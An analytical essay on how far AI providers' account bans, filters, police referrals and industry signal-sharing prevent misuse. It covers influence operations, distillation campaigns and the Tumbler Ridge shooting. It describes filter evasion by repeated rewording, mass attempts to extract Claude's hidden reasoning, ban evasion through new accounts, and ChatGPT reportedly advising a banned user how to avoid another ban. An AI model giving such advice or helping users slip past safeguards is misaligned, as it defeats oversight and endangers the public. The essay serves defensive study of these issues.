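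A ban can prevent propaganda from swaying an election only if it comes before the vote. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of September 28, 2025. Judging by the period the report covers, Anthropic closed the account at least two months after the vote. Well before Kenya's 2027 general election, Anthropic removed an account that was producing political posts in batches of 50, made to look like the views of ordinary citizens. That ban came early enough, but it may have prevented very little, because Anthropic found that the posts had not reached any real audience.

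Material made before a ban can still be published after it. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news for videos, and built a program to queue the videos for release on YouTube about a month ahead. Closing the accounts would stop Claude from writing more, but any videos already in the queue could still go out.

Anthropic rates eight of the nine influence operations it describes for reach on a scale of one to six, and seven of them score three or lower. The eighth, which scores four, was a Russian operation that used Claude to prepare material for daily broadcast on a radio station in the Central African Republic. A provider has almost no time to stop an item that airs the day Claude writes it, but can still prevent the next day's broadcast.

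OpenAI has also banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. A ban partway through such a campaign can prevent the model from writing more articles and posts for it. The number of pieces prevented is only a rough guide to the harm prevented, since most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people.

### How long the accounts lasted

Anthropic seldom gives the dates an outsider would need to calculate the time to ban. The longest operation in the August 2025 report was a nine-month campaign against Vietnam, in which an apparently Chinese group seems to have compromised telecommunications companies and government databases. Investigators found it during an ad hoc search. Anthropic says it added monitoring and informed the authorities, but does not mention a ban.

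The table applies the four questions to the cases with the most detail. Its account of what each ban stopped is partly inferred from what the user still needed, because Anthropic can rarely see what users do after a ban.

| Case | How long active | Delivered or done | What the ban stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Total not disclosed; at least 17 possible victims in a month | Break-ins, data theft, ransom notes | Claude's help against new victims | Stolen data and unpaid demands; payments not disclosed |
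| Espionage, September 2025 | Start not disclosed; bans spread over ten days | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions | More attacks from those accounts | Lasting access for other teams |
| Vietnam campaign | Nine months | Apparent access to telecoms and government data | No ban mentioned | Not disclosed |
| North Korean sign-ups, 2024 | Never used | Nothing | All use of the accounts | A hacking campaign without Claude |
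| Hacktivist, 2026 | One month, on stolen keys | Access to at least 14 organisations | Not disclosed | Stolen data and a public search engine |
| Mali surveillance | Not disclosed | A platform covering 25 million SIM cards | Further design work | The working platform |
| Gulf profiling system | Not disclosed | A pilot | Later stages, if built with Claude | Whether work continued is not disclosed |
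| Yemen weapons | Not disclosed | Guidance software, used up to a failed test | Further help and troubleshooting | An offline simulation toolkit |
| Russian drone swarm | At most about 15 weeks on the project | Control software, partly on real hardware | Further development | Code in the team's own files |
| Virus research platform | Not disclosed | Help with building the platform | Access for a few days | The platform and the research |
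| French fake news sites | At least 11 weeks | At least 8,913 articles | New articles | Whether the sites stayed online is not disclosed |
| Dating apps | At least two weeks | About 2.36 million messages | New messages | Users' losses not disclosed |

The North Korean accounts never made a request. For each of the other cases, Anthropic leaves out the date of the first harmful request, the date of the ban, or both. It may have good reasons, since attackers could use exact dates to work out what gave them away. But a provider could publish the median time to ban for each kind of misuse without helping any particular attacker much.

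### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They are a small part of all its bans, and Anthropic selected them because it had enough detail to work out which techniques the attackers used. The researchers matched each user's activity to MITRE's catalogue of such techniques.

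The holders of 560 of these accounts (67.3 percent) had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it to move around inside a network after breaking in. A late ban is less effective against preparation, the more common use, because finished malware works without the account. But the published figures do not show how many of the 560 had working malware when they were banned.

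The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Anthropic considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but it may also have become better at detecting dangerous users or caught fewer beginners. For example, if the number of dangerous users stayed at 33 while the total number of accounts fell from 100 to 59, the share would rise from 33 to 56 percent. The share could also have risen because dangerous users left more detailed records in the second period and so were more likely to enter the sample.

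These figures can't show how much harm the bans averted, because that depends on what the users would have done if they had kept their accounts. Anthropic banned all 832, so the study has no comparison group, and its published results describe techniques, not victims or losses. They also leave out how long each account was active. The 560 could include both someone who lost access before finishing a malicious program and someone who had already used one to rob ten companies.

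Researchers might be able to use delays in enforcement to estimate how much misuse faster enforcement prevents. Suppose a backlog meant that reviewers reached some accounts after one day and similar accounts after ten. If chance alone decided which accounts waited, researchers could compare how much help the two groups had obtained and, where victims came forward, how much damage they had done. Finding out what the users did with other models after they were banned would be harder.

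### Which cases become public

These reports leave out people the provider never caught, who may have got everything they wanted, and this makes enforcement look better than it is. But Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report for being notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse. A fraudster who loses an account after two requests is unlikely to get a case study, so the published cases probably overrepresent late bans.

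Providers also write these reports themselves. Anthropic describes all its cases as operations it disrupted, including the one behind the Malian platform, even though its ban did not affect the platform. For the weapons cases, it explains that disrupting an operation meant banning every account it could link to the people involved, so an operation can count as disrupted even if the weapons programme continues.

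Still, Anthropic has published unflattering facts, such as the return of the virus research platform and a refusal that a user overcame by asking again. Outsiders have also supported parts of its account. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that Microsoft linked attacks on hotel Wi-Fi users to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the radio operation in the Central African Republic and confirmed who was involved. This evidence helps establish what the attackers did, but not what they would have done without a ban.

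Martin also points out that the September report gives no overall figures for the misuse Anthropic detects, so readers can't tell whether a dozen serious cases are most of the problem or a tiny part of it. More disclosure would help, but companies may see little advantage in it. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, notes that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. He expects companies to stop sharing such findings unless someone encourages or requires them to. Ranking providers by the number of incidents they report would reward those that publish nothing.

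## How bans limit the number of attempts

Nearly all the users in Anthropic's case studies had obtained something before they lost their accounts. The case for counting a ban as prevention is strongest when the ban stops someone who is still trying. If a filter withholds the answer to a harmful request, and the provider closes the account because of that request, the user gets nothing, even if they needed only one answer.

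### Five tries instead of 500

Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests, and someone who needs a single answer keeps rewording the question. If every try has the same 1 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is

1 − 0.99^n.

If a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests and each try is independent, someone who tries 500 times has a 99.3 percent chance of getting at least one through, so the filter stops almost nobody who is that persistent. If the provider closes the account after five blocked tries, the chance falls to 4.9 percent. The ban doesn't make the filter more accurate, but the filter now has to block only five tries in a row. A petrol depot has no equivalent, because nobody is repeatedly trying to get past the valve that stops a tank from overflowing.

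A banned user may come back through another account, and each new account brings five more tries.

| Accounts used | Tries | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 15 | 14.0% |
| 10 | 50 | 39.5% |
| 14 | 70 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 500 | 99.3% |

One determined person could realistically open ten accounts. The propagandist in Bangladesh whom Anthropic banned had used 29, which at five tries each would give a 76.7 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Still, someone who has to open 14 accounts for an even chance of one answer is much worse off than someone who can keep trying from the same account.

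A slow ban gives a user more attempts, just as extra accounts would. If a user makes 45 more attempts between the fifth block and the account's closure, they have had 50 in total, as many as they would get from ten accounts that each closed after five. OpenAI usually gives organisations that send repeated high-risk requests seven days before it cuts them off. At one attempt every 20 minutes, that allows 504 more, and the ban would prevent almost nothing. A rule based on blocked attempts therefore works best when software closes or suspends the account immediately and people review the decision afterwards.

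### Recognising a failed try

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer uses one filter to check each request before it reaches the model and another to check the request and answer together. Both filters block harmful material immediately and log the incident. The developer temporarily suspends users who make repeated suspicious requests. If they continue, it warns them and then closes their account. The suspension and warning are fairer to people who have made a mistake, but each also gives a misuser a few more tries.

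Often the model declines a request, so no filter is triggered. If the provider doesn't log these refusals as possible misuse, the account keeps a clean record and the user can keep asking. The five-try limit then applies only to requests that trigger the filter, and the real number of tries may be far higher.

The provider also has to distinguish failed attempts at misuse from false alarms. Suppose harmless customers send 1,000 requests a year each, and the filter wrongly blocks one request in 1,000. If every block stays on the record for a year, about 0.37 percent of these customers will reach five blocks by chance and be banned. With ten million such customers, that is about 37,000 wrongful bans a year. Counting only blocks from the same week would prevent nearly all of these bans, but not those of virologists and others whose ordinary work repeatedly triggers the filter.

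### When tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of who makes it or how many came before. In practice, some people are better than others at getting past a filter, and people learn from their failures. The table compares the original example with two alternatives. In the first, a tenth of misusers get past the filter on 10 percent of attempts and the rest never do, so the average is still 1 percent. In the second, everyone starts with a 1 percent chance, which rises by one percentage point with each attempt, and they keep what they have learned when they change accounts.

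| Assumption | No ban, 500 tries | One account, 5 tries | Ten accounts, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 1% chance every time | 99.3% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| A tenth of misusers are skilled | 10.0% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Users learn from each try | 100% | 14.2% | over 99.9% |

When some misusers are skilled and others are not, a ban that nobody evades cuts successes by only a little more than half, because the filter alone would already have stopped most people. If each misuser can open ten accounts, nearly all of that benefit disappears. The provider fares worse when misusers learn as they try. Even with four accounts, or 20 tries, a learner has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 18 percent for someone whose odds never improve.

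Anthropic's September report describes an AI lab's repeated attempts to get the step-by-step reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, which Anthropic does not show in full. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At five tries per account, 12,000 requests would use up 2,400 accounts. That would stop almost any individual, but other labs in the same report had networks of about 5,000 accounts.

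The lab could reuse the technique that worked, so its success was worth far more than one answer. Suppose instead that a user needs five answers and has to get each one past the filter separately, with a 1 percent chance per try. With 500 tries, the chance of getting all five is about 56 percent. With 50 tries spread over ten accounts, it is only about 0.015 percent. A ban after a few failures is therefore much more effective against someone who needs several separate successes than against someone who needs only one.

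### When progress carries over

Bans offer less protection if they come after the model has delivered its answers. In the 20-answer project, where each answer has a 10 percent chance of triggering a ban, a user who returns after each ban keeps the earlier answers and is banned 1.9 times on average before finishing.

By chance, about one in seven users is never banned, while about one in nine is banned four or more times. A user's chance of finishing therefore depends on how many accounts they are willing to go through.

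| Accounts the user is prepared to use | Chance of getting all 20 answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 42.0% |
| 3 | 70.5% |
| 4 | 88.5% |
| 5 | 96.5% |

One replacement account roughly triples the chance of success, and five accounts are nearly always enough to succeed. Five accounts would have only a 22 percent chance of getting even one answer past the filter in the earlier example.

The delay and cost of replacing accounts are enough to make users give up when

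remaining work + (bans still to come × cost of each replacement) > what they are willing to spend.

Suppose the user gets one answer a day and will give the project 30 days. The answers take 20 days, which leaves ten for replacing banned accounts. The user can expect 1.9 bans, so the project isn't worth starting if each replacement takes more than 10 / 1.9 = 5.3 days. Because 1.9 is an average, an unlucky user may run out of time even if replacements are quicker.

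The replacement time needed to deter a user rises as the project advances. A user who has collected ten answers without a ban still has ten days to spare but can now expect only 0.9 bans before finishing, so the replacement time would have to be about 11 days to deter them. The same ban is therefore about twice as effective at deterring a beginner as someone who is half finished, even leaving aside people's reluctance to abandon work they have already done.

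In the safety case, identity checks make it harder for a banned novice to open another account, and the attempt is likely to attract suspicion. A week's delay and the risk of exposure may well stop someone with a few thousand dollars and a job to go to. A company or an intelligence service can assign an employee to the problem, so the delay costs it only a week's salary.

### How many banned users return

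The number of replacement accounts depends on how often banned users come back. In a simple model, a user returns with a fixed probability after each ban and otherwise gives up for good. The table applies this model to both examples, with no other limit on the number of accounts.

| Chance of returning after each ban | Getting one answer past the filter, ban after five blocks | Finishing the 20-answer project |
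|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| 90% | 34.0% | 82.6% |
| 99% | 83.7% | 98.1% |

Even if half of banned users return after each ban, banning users for failed attempts still stops more than 90 percent of those seeking one answer. Returning users matter more for the 20-answer project, because they keep the answers they have already collected.

Providers have so far described the return of banned users mostly through individual cases. OpenAI says that after a ban it may take steps to detect and stop attempts to open new accounts, but gives no figure for how often this works. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi propagandist to try again and has built detection for the operation's characteristic behaviour.

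Even a provider's own count of banned users who return would be hard to interpret, because it is only a minimum. Suppose the provider bans 100 people and later recognises 30 of them on new accounts. If it recognises only 60 percent of those who return, the true number is 50. The other 20 look like new customers, so the provider can't tell them apart from banned users who gave up.

The rate at which banned users return to social networks would be only a partial guide to AI services. A new social network account doesn't restore a banned user's followers or reputation, so returning is worth less to them. An AI model gives new and old customers the same help, which suggests that the return rate for AI services would probably be higher. But people who post abuse on impulse may be quicker to open another free account than someone who has to pay for access and fears the police. A useful study would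 have to separate casual rule-breakers from people pursuing a specific plan, because the second group is much smaller and matters more for serious harm.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest known re-registration campaigns come from companies that copy AI models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude and does not sell access to it in China.

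In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges, each made up of a request and its answer. The labs reached Claude through resellers that ran networks of accounts, so when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

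Anthropic later reported much larger numbers. In a letter to two US senators, it described 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). By September, it had attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July. The two figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together.

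| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba, June letter | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
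| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in a network that relayed customers' requests |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 used over ten days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not disclosed |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and they support the limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic campaigns for. Alibaba had no comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, and that in some of the February cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

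Banning a single account achieves very little here. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Closing one account at the start of a peak day would have reduced that day's total by about 0.03 percent. Anthropic eventually banned the whole first pool, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Even if the move had interrupted traffic for a full day at the peak rate, Alibaba would have lost only about 2 percent of the 151 million exchanges.

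Progress carries over completely, because all the answers end up in the same training data. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains that the copy's quality depends partly on how many answers the copier obtains and partly on how much computing power it has. A ban can therefore make the copy worse without preventing it. The timing of the ban also matters. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, when cutting off the supply of answers could still make a difference.

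Bans may not make much difference, because a lab may need quite few exchanges. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can considerably improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. DeepSeek's share of the February total was only a little over 150,000 exchanges. At Alibaba's peak rate, a lab could collect that many in about 72 minutes.

All three labs from the February announcement appear again in the September report. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July are about 80 times its earlier total. Some of that growth may reflect better detection, and well-funded companies are not typical banned users. But closing these labs' accounts and exposing them publicly did not stop them.

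A campaign to copy Claude's outputs is hard to detect because a typical request, such as one for a careful data analysis, looks harmless. Only the repetition of similar requests across hundreds of coordinated accounts reveals it. Anthropic therefore now tries to trace the accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together instead of one at a time. It can require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity or lose access. It also now summarises Claude's reasoning, which makes the copied material less useful for training. Unlike a ban, summarising still works when the copier changes accounts.

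### Moving to another model

A banned user doesn't have to return to the same provider. Zhipu, a Chinese lab, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. According to Anthropic, Fable's stronger safeguards disrupted the attempt until Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the leading model of another American lab, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

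In that case, Fable's safeguards succeeded, but other models' safeguards partly failed. Zhipu did not have to leave Anthropic entirely, because one of the substitutes was an older Anthropic model. Users who already work with several models can switch even more easily, as the operator of the covert platform for life scientists did with biology questions.

A user loses no more time to a ban than it takes to switch to the quickest adequate substitute. Suppose that staying with one provider would mean spending 40 days on replacement accounts. If another model can do the same job and takes ten days to set up, the user loses only ten days, and making it harder to re-register doesn't increase that loss. If no other model is good enough, the user loses the full 40 days. A ban by the provider of the best model is therefore most effective when that model is far better than the others at the user's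 task.

A banned user can switch to a downloadable, open-weight model, which no account ban can block. Nobody counts failed attempts on such a model, so the user can make hundreds of thousands of them. If a task needs the newest closed model, a ban might still delay the user until an open model can do the task.

Failing to stop banned users from distilling a model can also weaken the bans on other users. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled copy can keep strong coding abilities while learning little of the original's safety training. Anthropic found that distilling a leading model can help give the copy dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If a lab publishes a copy of Claude for anyone to download, as Anthropic fears, people Anthropic has banned can use some of Claude's abilities without an account.

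A ban that sends an attacker to an equally good model reduces the harm that the provider's own model contributes to, but leaves the total number of attacks almost unchanged. A provider measuring only its own model's contribution can therefore ignore this displacement, while a government estimating how many attacks will happen has to find out what banned users did next.

### Sharing signals between companies

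Providers can close off some of these routes by warning one another. Suppose three providers have equally good filters and each bans a user after five blocked tries. Someone who uses up the tries at all three gets 15 in total and a 14.0 percent chance of an answer. If all three recognise the person after the first ban, the chance stays at 4.9 percent. The benefit grows with the number of providers, but much of it disappears if just those with the weakest filters stay out.

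AI companies share information about threats mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In 2025, its members agreed to share information voluntarily, including details of suspected attackers and technical traces that help identify them. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security weaknesses. The Forum says this has helped members improve their safeguards, but gives no figures. It plans to try sharing with AI companies that are not members.

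When one company reports a jailbreak, the report can help others improve their filters, which lowers the chance that any single try passes. If that chance falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance that a user with ten accounts succeeds falls from 39.5 percent to 22 percent. Sharing information about a suspect instead reduces the number of tries, provided the other companies can recognise the same person under different account details.

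One company's warning about a suspect can help another company find misuse. After OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to misusing its service, Anthropic found the Kenyan operation that wrote political posts in batches.

Results against distillation have been less encouraging so far. Anthropic was already sharing technical traces with other labs, cloud companies and authorities in February. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts at copying. The White House promised that same month to pass on intelligence about foreign campaigns, according to The Next Web. Alibaba's campaign took place after that promise. The cooperation did not prevent the campaign, though it may have limited its size.

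Sharing information may achieve more in future because several labs depended on the same resellers. Some of Alibaba's accounts, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A company that identifies one reseller's network can therefore disrupt more than one campaign, and so can any other company it informs.

Shared signals can also spread mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. If other providers had automatically copied those bans, the customers would have lost access everywhere and had to appeal to each company separately. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic investigated because of OpenAI's warning but made its own decision. Separate investigations are slower than a shared blacklist and give misusers more time, but a customer misjudged by one company can still get a fair hearing from another.

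## Police referral, warnings to victims and repaired filters

Closing an account takes away the user's access to the model but does not change what they want to do. By then the provider has usually learned something about what the user was planning, how they got past the safeguards, and perhaps whom they meant to harm. Besides sharing this with other AI companies, the provider can tell the police, warn the intended victims, or improve its filters. Any of these may prevent more harm than closing the account.

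| What the provider does | Whose harm it can still prevent | How quickly it must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the police | Anyone this user may attack | Early enough for officers to find the user and step in |
| Warns intended victims | The people or organisations it reaches | Early enough for them to protect themselves |
| Improves its filters | Victims of later users | Before the next user tries the same method |

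A referral can still work when a ban no longer does, because the police act against the person and not the account. In the earlier hospital example, a ban on day 7 came too late to stop the attack, but a referral that day would have given the police two days. A referral can prevent the harm only if

time to referral + police response time < time to harm,

and only if the police can stop the attack once they respond. An anonymous hacker in another country may be out of their reach, while a teenager at a known address usually isn't.

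### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees debated whether to tell the police, Mother Jones reports. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them.

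Two months after the ban, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) set out a similar rule for the public. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company might refer the case to the police. It did not refer cases that involved only self-harm, out of respect for people's privacy.

The user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, got around the ban with a second account. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

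OpenAI found the second account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, had named the attacker. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, explained this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that the attacker had somehow evaded the systems meant to keep banned users from opening new accounts. OpenAI gave the second account to the police after finding it.

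O'Leary promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police and better detection of people who evade bans. OpenAI also loosened its referral criteria. A case can now qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of the violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI says it would refer the June 2025 account to the police under these criteria if it discovered the account today. In April 2026 OpenAI dropped the earlier "may" and stated that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

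The word "imminent" is still there, although the attack was at least 225 days away when OpenAI banned the first account. If the company would now refer that account, it must either interpret the word loosely or see signs of urgency in the conversations that it has not made public.

OpenAI's ban met the timing part of the two-part test, since the company closed the account more than seven months before the shooting. It failed the other part because losing one account did not stop the attacker. She could open another, and she may not have needed a chatbot to carry out the shooting.

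### What the second account reportedly contained

Mother Jones published the first public description of the conversations in September 2026. Its reporter, Mark Follman, said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken with several people who knew about the case (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). OpenAI declined to answer his questions, so the claims in the next paragraph come from Mother Jones alone.

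According to the magazine, the conversations that led to the ban discussed an attack on a well-known shopping mall. On the second account, the user told ChatGPT about the ban, and it gave advice on avoiding another. It refused some violent requests, but the user got around the refusals. The conversations covered weapons, fantasies of mass killing and a wish for notoriety, and continued until the day of the attack.

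If this is accurate, OpenAI had a second chance to notice the danger, with more recent evidence than in June 2025. Follman asked whether the company's systems ever flagged the second account, and OpenAI has not told him. Either the monitoring missed material much like what it had caught before, or it flagged the account and the failure came later, in the review or the decision about what to do.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called the details shocking. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine article does not describe its sources, and quotes an RCMP spokesman as saying that every company asked for information in the investigation had complied. The police therefore probably have the records that would confirm or correct the magazine's version.

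### The lawsuits and the inquest

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in northern California. Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that staff and students from the school filed 30 more in September 2026. Global News counts 37 claims in total against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the attacker's conversations to the police.

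The new suits also address motive, alleging that employees recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The internal debate is established, but who decided against a referral, and why, is still disputed.

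British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, a move he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month the province itself sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

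OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' suits. It argues that courts in British Columbia should hear them because the witnesses and records are there, and because the case involves the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument does not address whether OpenAI should have called the police.

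The province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, has ordered a public inquest, in which a jury of five to seven people hears witnesses and recommends ways to prevent similar deaths. It will examine AI's role, how the attacker got her weapons, whether public institutions failed, and what mental health care is available in remote areas. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the inquest does not have to wait for the police investigation to end. The inquest may show better than the lawsuits what could have prevented the attack, because it considers all the safeguards together, not just OpenAI's.

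### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

The police already knew about Van Rootselaar, so a report from OpenAI would have added to several earlier warnings. In 2023 they went to her home after she started a fire while under the influence of drugs. At one point they confiscated guns from the home, but the owner later got them back. She also had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment.

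That can support either side. Officers who had returned the guns might have filed OpenAI's report and done nothing more. Or they might have taken descriptions of a mass shooting much more seriously than a fire, especially from someone with that history. Threat assessment specialists, who try to identify people likely to commit violence, find that before many mass shootings, different people each knew something worrying but nobody knew all of it.

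Another uncertainty is when the attacker got access to the guns she used. Authorities say they were not the ones police had confiscated. If she already had access to them in June 2025, a search then might have found them. If she got them later, police would have had to keep watching her or stop her from acquiring them.

The chance of success can shrink quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the police seriously follow up half of such referrals, find grounds to act in 40 percent of those, and in half of those cases do something that still prevents an attack eight months later. Referrals then prevent 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 of the attacks, or one in ten. An engineer would not accept a safeguard that fails nine times in ten as a protection layer, but a referral takes a company little effort, and a one in ten chance of saving eight people is still worth a great deal.

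A referral from OpenAI could still have been useful even though the police already knew her, but it might not have prevented the shooting. Eby said that, from the outside, the company seemed to have had an opportunity to prevent the deaths, but that he was trying not to rush to judgment.

### Where to set the threshold

If a provider lowers its threshold for referral, it reports more future attackers but also sends the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose 2,000 users a year reach the last stage of a provider's review, four of them would attack someone if nobody intervened, and the police prevent a quarter of the attacks by people the provider refers.

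| Rule (invented numbers) | People referred | Future attackers among them | Others referred | Attacks prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: credible and imminent threat | 40 | 1 | 39 | 0.25 |
| Flexible: serious risk, no stated plan | 400 | 3 | 397 | 0.75 |

Every two years, the flexible rule prevents one more attack but also leads the provider to refer 716 more people who would not have attacked anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what the police do. A visit from an officer and a mental health nurse may help someone who is in trouble but not dangerous, while sending armed officers to the door of a frightened or suicidal person may cause a death.

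The strict rule requires the provider to wait until an attack seems close, when the police have the least time to act, and these numbers don't reflect that weakness. At Florida State University, the clearest request came three minutes before the first shot.

### The dispute over a duty to warn

American law has dealt with a similar problem in psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In that case, a patient had told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her.

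People who want a similar duty for AI companies point out that the companies often hold evidence no one else can see. Friends and strangers can report a threat on social media, but only the user and the provider can see a chatbot conversation. The provider also has the user's exact words, sometimes from many months of conversations. An American law enforcement specialist told Mother Jones that organisations often document a worry about violence, discuss it, and then talk themselves out of reporting it.

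But a therapist has met the patient, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads the words of a stranger, one of more than 800 million users. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, warns that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police have often responded badly to reports. After the shooting, OpenAI explained its caution by citing the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. People who expect a company to report them, including those who would have accepted help, may also stop writing about violent thoughts.

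German distrusts mass referral but believes that a company should be liable if its product encourages people to do harm. This approach would put more pressure on companies over what their chatbots answer and less over whom they report. It would not help when a chatbot properly refused a user who was dangerous anyway.

A threat assessment team could reduce the number of harmful police visits. Such teams combine mental health and police expertise, collect information from several sources, and then decide how to intervene. If a provider could send uncertain cases to one, a flag would not have to lead straight to a police visit. But the team needs time, so it suits a threat months away better than one hours away.

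### Canadian and American law in December 2026

Canada's main proposal is the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June 2026 as Bill C-34. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and require it to issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill does not require the risk to be imminent, so its test is broader than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025.

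The Commission must write the guidelines, but the bill itself does not require chatbot companies to notify the police. The government might be able to add this duty later, because the bill allows regulations on how companies must handle users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The bill also does not require companies to search for harmful content, and companies that don't search will have little to report.

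Chatbot companies would have a firmer duty during the conversation. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This intervention would come before any harm, but it would depend on the user accepting help.

The bill is not yet law. The parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Most of the debate concerns a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, not police referral. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations.

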